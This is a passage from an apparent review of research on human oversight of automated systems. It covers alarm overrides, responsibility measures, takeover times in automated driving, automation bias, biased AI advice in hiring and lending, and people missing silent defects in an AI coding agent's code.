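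Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always obey the alarm, even though the ruined milk costs nearly seven times as much as the delay. These alarms are true 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimated that, without the sensor, they could judge correctly nine times out of ten whether a tank was empty. Even when their judgement contradicts the alarm, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the tank is empty. Starting the wash then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, against about 748 for going to look.

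On the same figures, checking would be worthwhile only if the operator's own judgement were wrong less than about once in 600 times. Operators claimed far lower accuracy on average, but that level is possible in a particular case. A full tank lasts about four hours, so someone who filled one ten minutes ago has an excellent reason to doubt an alarm indicating that it is empty. Overrides are most valuable in such cases, which an average accuracy of nine in ten does not reflect.

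### Workload

The first two calculations assume that the operator is free to attend to the problem. A remote assistant who supports many vehicles may not be. The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy is

number of vehicles × minutes per request ÷ minutes between requests from each vehicle

In an illustrative fleet of 100 vehicles, each vehicle sends a help request every 20 minutes, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The fleet sends five requests a minute, which fully occupies five assistants. If bad weather makes every vehicle send requests four times as often, the fleet needs twenty assistants.

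Five assistants are enough in normal conditions only if requests arrive perfectly evenly. If six vehicles need help at once, one must wait, and assistants with no spare time can never catch up. With a sixth assistant, each would be free about a sixth of the time.

The formula also assumes that vehicles keep requesting help at the same rate while they wait. A vehicle stopped to wait for help would probably make no new requests, which limits the queue but not the disruption. Suppose that, during the surge, each vehicle requests help again after five minutes of driving, and there are still five assistants. The fleet would settle into a state with 25 vehicles moving, 5 receiving help and 70 waiting, for about 14 minutes each. That wait is tolerable if a car is parked at the kerb, but help that arrives so late is useless if the car needs it within seconds.

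Averages are most misleading when many systems fail for the same reason, and only records from fleets in service can show how large real surges are. *Safe staffing arrangements*, the Energy Institute's guide for process plants, gives the example of a site-wide power failure and notes that a high workload may limit the team's ability to detect, diagnose or respond to a later hazard. A plant also overstates how many staff it will have in an emergency if it counts the same person for two roles. The NRC advises that people who may have to operate equipment by hand during a fire should not also be in the fire brigade for that fire.

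### The operator's share of the outcome

Even an operator who has time to act and the final say may add little to what the machine would have done alone. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, measures this contribution using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while an outcome we already know has an entropy of zero. The operator's share, which Douer and Meyer call comparative causal responsibility, is

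Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system finally takes, and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the action before we know Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. In the model, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the operator.

Suppose an alarm signals an operator to stop a machine in half the cases and to let it run in the other half. In each row of this illustrative table, the operator stops the machine half the time, so H(Z) is one bit.

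| What the operator does | Remaining uncertainty | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alarm | 0 bits | 0% |
| Goes against the alarm one time in ten | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Decides without regard to the alarm | 1 bit | 100% |

If the operator always follows the alarm, anyone who knows what the alarm did also knows what the operator did, so the operator contributes nothing.

The ratio measures influence rather than good judgement. Someone who goes against the alarm at random one time in ten scores the same 47 per cent as someone who does so for good reasons. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates scores zero, even if the results are disastrous, because the alarm still determines the action.

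Douer and Meyer avoid this problem when they apply the model to a weapon that picks out targets. They assume an ideally rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When they are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good at the task, and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor. An operator who weighs the consequences of errors very differently from the machine's designers will rely on the machine less, which raises the operator's share even when the machine is better at the task.

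The model leaves out time and assumes that the person and the machine stay the same, so it can't account for learning, fatigue or having only four seconds to act. A low share also doesn't prove that the operator lacked effective control. The cheese factory operator scores zero because a sensible operator would always obey the alarm, but the operator could still have walked over to the tank and looked inside. The score is better evidence that obeying was reasonable than that the operator was powerless. When Douer and colleagues described a case in which an obedient operator ruined a full tank, the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all held the operator fully responsible. This evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers questioned only five people.

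The ratio cannot be calculated for a single accident, because it depends on how often each action would occur over many cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures for past events. One compares what the operator should have believed given all the available information with what they should have believed from the machine's information alone and from their own information alone. It is 0 if the operator's own information added nothing and 1 if the machine's added nothing.

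The other measure is of how reasonable the operator's action was. It is e raised to the expected utility of the chosen action, divided by e raised to that of the best one, so the best action scores one and worse actions score less. The result depends on the scale of the utilities. At the cheese factory, the expected loss from checking a doubtful alarm is about 737 shekels greater than from obeying it. The score for checking is almost zero if utilities are in shekels, but 0.48 if they are in thousands of shekels. An investigator would have to justify the scale before using the score to judge anyone.

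### Human involvement as computation

Chiodo and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether the person's answers can affect the machine's output at all. They model the person and the machine together as an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. The person is the oracle in the sense that the developer cannot predict their answers, which may be wrong, and must build a machine that can use whatever they say.

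A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A route planner that asks whether the driver prefers speed or economy, and then proposes the same route either way, has not made a real query. The three arrangements described earlier then correspond to standard ideas in the theory of computation:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries. It computes a total function, which means that each input has a fixed output whoever the person is, and the person can only halt it.
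- In an endpoint action, the machine makes one real query and gives the answer as its output. This is a many-one reduction.
- In an involved interaction, the machine can make any number of real queries and go on computing after each one. This is a Turing reduction.

The definitions make it harder for a company to pass off token questions as human control. But checking whether a system meets them may require analyzing the whole computation, because whether one question matters can depend on the others. The definitions also leave out human limits. A planner could ask a driver twenty yes-or-no questions or list all 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. The two are computationally equivalent, but no driver could use the list. They also model the driver as an oracle that answers instantly, so they do not distinguish having an hour to decide from having four seconds.

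The main distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) is whether the system can produce a decision without a person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If it runs by default but the person can redirect it, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch. A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if the person can only say yes or no, whereas Chiodo and colleagues would call it trivial monitoring. A gate is safer if the operator falls asleep, since nothing happens without approval. Baum and Laux also point out that automatic emergency braking is too fast for anyone to act as a switch, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

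Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interactions because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. This splits one large black box into several small ones and gives the person more chances to notice a problem, but it also makes responsibility harder to trace. If a bank employee answers a dozen questions while software assesses a loan, each answer may change the next question, and each question may change how the employee sees the case. Even a complete log may not show which answer led to a bad decision. If the employee only approves or rejects the result, their part is clear but the reasoning behind the result is not. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility "unavoidable".

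They argue for the trade-off in prose and do not prove it from their definitions, so it is probably better to treat it as a tendency. Investigators could sometimes rerun the software with one answer changed, though they would have to guess how the employee would have answered any new questions. At the other end of the trade-off, a single approval makes it easy to find out who approved the loan, but that person may have understood so little about how the software reached its result that it would be unfair to blame them.

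## Simulator experiments on taking back control

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator lets the automation drive. After a while, an obstacle appears or the car signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. These measurements can replace the invented response times in the calculation about the overtaking car, if we are careful about what the researchers timed.

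### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from the event or request that calls for a takeover until the driver intervenes, which may be by braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies provided 520 average times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

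The range is wide partly because people take back control more slowly when they have more time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern at much shorter intervals.

| Time available | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
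| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. Takeover time therefore reflects how urgent they think the situation is, as well as how fast they can move. Because people speed up when harm is closer, the time they take to intervene depends partly on the time available.

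In urgent situations, where a collision was usually no more than eight seconds away, drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average, half the 4.5 seconds assumed in the illustrative calculation. At that speed, even with half a second added for the car, the driver would meet the four-second deadline. The assumed figures may still not be too pessimistic, because these studies stop timing when the driver begins to brake or steer, before the car has moved out of the motorcyclist's way. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, and collisions depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was slower.

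Takeover times vary by situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers that took a mean of only 1.14 seconds. Each manufacturer's mean fell between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

Some cars give less warning than any of these averages. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that their automated steering could not handle. One asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for either request would almost certainly be too late, and so would have to notice the drift unaided. The paper describes 2.72 seconds as the minimum for a safe takeover, but this is the average from Zhang and colleagues, and many drivers need longer.

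### What makes drivers faster

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different studies.

| Comparison | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A takeover request, rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A request by sound or vibration, rather than a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
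| The second takeover, rather than the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |

The figures for sound and vibration, anticipation, and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. The benefit of practice is better established, and is large compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers would probably achieve more than inventing new kinds of takeover request. They also suggest better sensors, which would give drivers more time.

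Requests cannot help in a silent failure, but practice might, and so would putting the phone down.

### Touching the wheel and regaining control

Many studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, so a startled jerk of the wheel would count as a takeover. Several studies found that drivers who were short of time or mentally busy responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. A fast takeover may therefore be a sign of trouble, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the chance of a crash.

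One review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully, and another judged ten seconds adequate. Both figures are several times the average takeover time, which suggests that drivers still have much to do after they put a hand on the wheel.

Drivers can respond late even when they do not have to move their eyes or hands very far, so researchers need to compare them with people driving manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared the two using three hazards that developed on the road. With the automation on, drivers began a relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most drivers acted before they were forced to.

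Drivers may continue to drive worse after the takeover. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports that simulator studies have found poorer manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation, and that longer periods seem to make these effects worse. These effects follow minutes or hours of automation. Bainbridge was more worried about skills that fade over years, which researchers can study better in professional pilots than in volunteers who are new to automated cars.

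Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This only partly supports Bainbridge's argument, because the pilots had kept their handling skills better than she feared but struggled with the kind of knowledge a person needs to decide when and how to override.

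### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that many drivers crash while looking straight at the obstacle, so telling drivers to pay attention may not be enough. They used a real car on a test track in Sweden, and all 106 participants worked for Volvo. In two of the three experiments, 76 drivers in total supervised highly reliable automation for half an hour while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane and revealed a rubbish bag or a stationary balloon car about 60 metres ahead, which left the driver about three seconds to react. The test car gave no warning and did not brake.

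Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object while looking at it. Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training on the car's limitations, and the other sixteen had written instructions. The researchers had told them to intervene whenever necessary and had given objects in the lane as an example. Drivers who looked away for too long received a reminder. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes.

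Keeping hold of the wheel did not prevent crashes either. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. Of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel, nine crashed (30 per cent), compared with twelve of the other 46 (26 per cent). The hands-on drivers did not steer any earlier than the others. Of all the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel during the conflict and almost half never steered.

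The best explanation is that the drivers who crashed were waiting for the car to act. In interviews afterwards, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the automation to deal with the object, although the researchers had told them otherwise. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. As Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge, drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers.

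Attention still mattered, since most of the drivers who crashed had spent less time looking at the road during the preceding half-hour and were less likely to be looking at it just before the object came into view. But almost everyone was looking by the time they had to act. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these drivers lacked epistemic access, because they saw the object without understanding that they had to respond to it.

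Telling drivers to pay attention cannot give them that understanding. A driver supervising the car has to judge whether it is about to respond, and after it has driven faultlessly for half an hour, the driver can reasonably guess that it will. Drivers could intervene at the slightest doubt, but they would then take over many times when the car was about to do the right thing. The judgment is even harder for the driver of the overtaking car, because the swerve looks at first like an ordinary return to the lane.

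Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. That is a reasonable response to their results, although 55 of the 76 drivers did avoid the object. Drivers were a useful but unreliable safeguard for this obstacle at this distance.

### Driver monitoring and repeated use

Newer cars track the driver's eyes instead of checking for hands on the wheel. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this monitoring with 45 drivers in a Munich simulator. Each completed five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart. The drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty.

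Near the end of the fifth drive, the automation failed silently. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier, while the display still showed it as active. A driver who passed the sign at 30 km/h had almost six seconds before hitting the barrier, which Nkusi and colleagues consider enough time for an attentive driver to react.

For 22 of the drivers, the automation had worked faultlessly until then. Two of them crashed and another six came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. The other 23 had met five situations in each drive that the automation couldn't handle, such as heavy rain or a difficult left turn. Each time, an alert to take over sounded four seconds before the automation switched off. One of these drivers crashed and three more came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. This group also reacted significantly faster to the silent failure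 than the first group.

| | No announced limits | Five announced limits in each drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of crashing | 6 | 3 |

The result suggests that occasional takeovers keep drivers ready for a failure that comes without a request to take over. This is consistent with the benefit of practice that Zhang and colleagues measured. Drivers who had experienced the system's limits trusted it less and looked more often at the instrument display, which showed whether the automation was on. The eye monitoring does not explain this difference, since both groups looked away from the road about a fifth of the time.

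The evidence is weaker than it would be from a single randomised experiment, because Nkusi and colleagues ran the groups as separate studies several months apart, and eight of the drivers who encountered limits drove every day, compared with three of the others. The difference between two crashes and one is not meaningful by itself. But if the effect is real, it is one of Bainbridge's ironies. As engineers remove the limits, drivers will have fewer chances to practise and be less prepared for the failures that remain.

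### Shared and traded steering

Another way to keep drivers ready is to give them something to do. The overtaking example comes from a Delft experiment by George and colleagues, which compared two ways for a driver and an automated system to use the same steering wheel. In haptic shared control, both turn the wheel at once, and the driver feels the automation's push and can follow or resist it. In traded control, only one steers at a time.

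In the traded version, the automation's authority fell to zero when the driver applied a torque, or twisting force, of more than 0.2 newton metres, roughly the twist from a 100-gram weight hanging on the rim of a steering wheel. The automation gradually took over again once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. A driver who relaxed their grip after dodging one motorcyclist could therefore return control to the automation without meaning to.

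The 24 participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. Wearing virtual reality headsets, they drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of country road nine times, once manually and four times with each kind of steering. Their car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and the other traffic at 40, so they repeatedly had to overtake despite oncoming vehicles. Once in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The experimenters had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to step in when it behaved unsafely.

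Shared control performed better on four measures. George and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a measure varied between runs, so we cannot use them as seconds in the time inequality.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
| Greatest torque the driver used | 0.57 standard deviations lower |
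| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations higher |

The two largest differences may be partly due to how the researchers defined reactions and takeovers. In shared control, a reaction began when the driver and the automation first pushed against each other, while in traded control it began when the driver gained authority over the wheel. Takeovers were counted in much the same way. A driver already steering alongside the automation may therefore be recorded as reacting sooner, and more often, than one who must first cross a threshold. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it is defined the same way for both, and it is also closer to what matters to the motorcyclist. It was better under shared control, but by the smallest margin of the four measures. The amount of conflict at the wheel,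 the smoothness of the driving and the number of small steering corrections did not differ detectably.

After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and what drivers did, and confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The car followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to any driver. Designers could therefore make drivers feel understood by tuning the steering, without making the car any more responsive to them.

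Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control. Shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control, which counts against complacency as an explanation. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like the driver's own action. The result could also be due to chance, since the study tested fifteen predictions. At the least, it is a reason not to accept a driver's feeling of control as evidence of effective control.

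Participants felt highly responsible with both kinds of steering. George and colleagues think that telling them beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them feel that way, even where the system may have made the responsibility hard to fulfil. In written answers, participants complained about forces that opposed their intentions and about the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. One participant felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force the car into certain moves.

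George and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for a method of measuring meaningful human control, rather than general findings about drivers. Their sample was small and uniform, and they measured each complex idea with a single question. Participants could not brake. Both kinds of steering were deliberately simple, and the traded version lacked the sound alerts and takeover requests that a commercial system might have. A better version of traded control could narrow or close the gap.

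### What simulators cannot show

People in an experiment usually know that something may go wrong. In Delft, the automation failed on all eight automated runs, so participants would soon have learned to expect it. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes another simulator study, in which each person had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine takeovers. The automation ran for at most a minute before each takeover request, which gave seven seconds' warning. This design is sensible for comparing warnings, but not for predicting how a commuter would respond to the first request in six months. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition. Since people take over about one second faster the second time, the average takeover time across the studies is probably too short for drivers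 caught by surprise.

Nkusi and colleagues made their experiment more realistic by waiting almost two hours, spread over about ten days, before the failure. Even so, drivers who had not encountered the system's limits seemed to take shorter glances away from the road in the last session than in the one before. They may have guessed that the researchers had planned something for the end. Real failures can be much rarer than one in two hours, and nobody can run a laboratory study long enough to reproduce the boredom and confidence that come from a year without one.

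The absence of danger may bias the results in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers who feel safe have less reason to hurry, so they might respond faster on a real road. They might also take risks in a simulator that they would never take in traffic. Test tracks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Victor and colleagues' participants sat in a real car, but the obstacle was soft, there was no other traffic, and a safety driver sat behind them. Some may have let the car hit a rubbish bag because they thought it would do no harm, an explanation that would be much less plausible if the obstacle were a motorcyclist.

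These biases partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of an effect more than its size in seconds. We can be fairly confident that holding a phone slows a takeover and that practice speeds it up, but we cannot apply the figures of 2.72 seconds or a 28 per cent crash rate to drivers on a public road.

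## Experiments on overruling automated recommendations

A loan officer may have an hour to consider a program's recommendation and can reject it with one click. An effective override then depends on the officer noticing that the recommendation is wrong and rejecting it. Experimenters can test this directly because they can choose which recommendations will be wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they do the wrong thing because the system recommended it.

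*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used a simple flight simulation to test how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. Students had to steer and watch a set of gauges at the same time. Some had an aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

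The first result is more worrying for oversight, because the students with the aid did worse than they would have without it. They took the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong. This saves attention and is sensible when the aid is nearly always right, but it leads people to miss the same events the aid misses.

### Overseeing discriminatory advice

Professionals in a much larger experiment followed the machine far less readily, but they still did not correct its bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending. The study first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a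 loan to repay.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of program: a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" AI, which used neither characteristic. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers if their borrower had repaid more. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the generic one and a third had the fair one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

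| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the bankers' chosen borrowers | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Units repaid if bankers had always followed the AI | n/a | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums done by the recruiters' chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done if recruiters had always followed the AI | n/a | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Professionals without an AI chose no better than chance, and having one did not improve their results.

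The generic AI still influenced the professionals. Without an AI, they tended to choose women over men, but with the generic AI they tended to choose men and chose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the German professionals' bias against Italians. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. They overrode the AI very often, partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

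The experiment probably makes the professionals look worse at their jobs than they are. They had to use facts such as age and income to guess how well strangers could add, and never learned whether they had guessed correctly. The researchers also did not test the programs on a separate set of applicants, so following the AI might work less well with new ones. Neither problem explains why choices were more biased against Italians with the generic AI, a bias that a human reviewer was supposed to prevent.

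### Sensitivity and suspicion

The number of times people override a machine therefore tells us little about how well they oversee it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating two things with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they have. The usual measure of sensitivity is

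d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. We can compare the bank reviewer in the earlier calculation with two invented colleagues.

| | Frauds caught | Genuine payments blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| More suspicious reviewer | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
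| More perceptive reviewer | 80% | 3% | 2.7 |

If a bank counted only the frauds caught, it would rate both colleagues equally, even though the suspicious one is no better than the original reviewer at recognising fraud. Benk and Miller (2026) apply the same theory to interface design, which can change how much evidence people want before they accept or reject an output.

Too much suspicion of an automated system also causes errors. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment with 373 people, participants wrongly rejected the AI's confident accusations. A reviewer who does this could look independent while making the results worse.

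Langer and colleagues' paper is a theoretical proposal, and it is harder to apply to discrimination than to fraud. A payment is either fraudulent or not, but whether a recommendation is unfair depends on which standard of fairness somebody chooses. If fairness means ignoring gender and nationality, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment seem to have had very low sensitivity. However, some of them may have noticed the discrimination and not objected to it, in which case better detection would not have changed their decisions.

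### Silent defects in computer code

People who are motivated to check a machine's work may still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. Each participant used it for six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automated test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the test did not catch.

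Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the automated test before handing in their work, but the instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions. They readily spotted the failures that the test revealed, but fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

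One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges and refunds, and the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards finding and fixing each defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
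|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In 23 tasks, the largest group of failures, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work, and so had no evidence of the defect to interpret. In five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these participants had causal power, since they could edit every line, but lacked epistemic access.

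Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair itself.

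Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. A manager could not use such ratings to compare two programmers, because people use the scale differently.

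The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Programmers may check more carefully when a defect could harm their customers, but they would often have far more code to check than in these exercises.

### Reliable tools and complacent supervisors

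The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that a more reliable tool tends to make its supervisor worse. They call this "the control problem". It includes Bainbridge's points about speed, attention and fading skills, but they focus on trust. People keep checking a tool that often fails, but they stop looking for errors once it has worked well for long enough, particularly if they have other work to do. Zerilli and colleagues add that experts seem as prone to complacency as novices, and that training does little to prevent it.

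They conclude that a tool should generally not take over a high-stakes decision unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. People supervising a tool that accurate may be just as complacent, but they have few errors to miss. If no tool meets this standard for the whole decision, an organisation can automate only the parts where one does and leave the rest to people, who would then do some of the work themselves instead of only monitoring a tool.

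Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception for tools that are obviously imperfect but have information that people lack, such as programs that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. A judge who knows that the program is often wrong is more likely to keep thinking about the case. Zerilli and colleagues still urge great caution, because people may become complacent again as such programs improve.

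They illustrate their approach with a tool that New Zealand's accident compensation scheme planned to introduce in 2018. The scheme handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. The tool could approve simple claims without anyone having to monitor it, but it could not decline any, and it passed doubtful or complex claims to staff to decide. If it wrongly approved a claim, the scheme would lose money, but no injured person would lose cover.

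The newer experiments support only part of this argument. The coding agent made errors in four of six tasks, so by Zerilli and colleagues' reasoning its supervisors should have stayed alert. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the last three, yet they failed to fix 17 of the 35 silent defects in the second half. An unreliable tool may make people suspicious without giving them the skill to find its errors. The Joint Research Centre experiment also shows that professionals can distrust a tool that would have improved their results. However, they had no feedback to show them that it was reliable, whereas Zerilli and colleagues discuss supervisors who have seen a tool succeed many times.

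A tool that beats experts on average may still make mistakes that any expert would notice. Removing the expert would then give up an easy way to improve the results. So we need to know which errors the tool and the experts each make, as well as how many.

### Can policy rely on reviewers?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and suppliers can then avoid responsibility by pointing to the human reviewer. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, give evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public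 review. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly states that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

But reviewers do sometimes catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do so because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. The same staff may have deferred to the tool at other times. Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality*, describes caseworkers in the county who were tempted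 to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the tool's.

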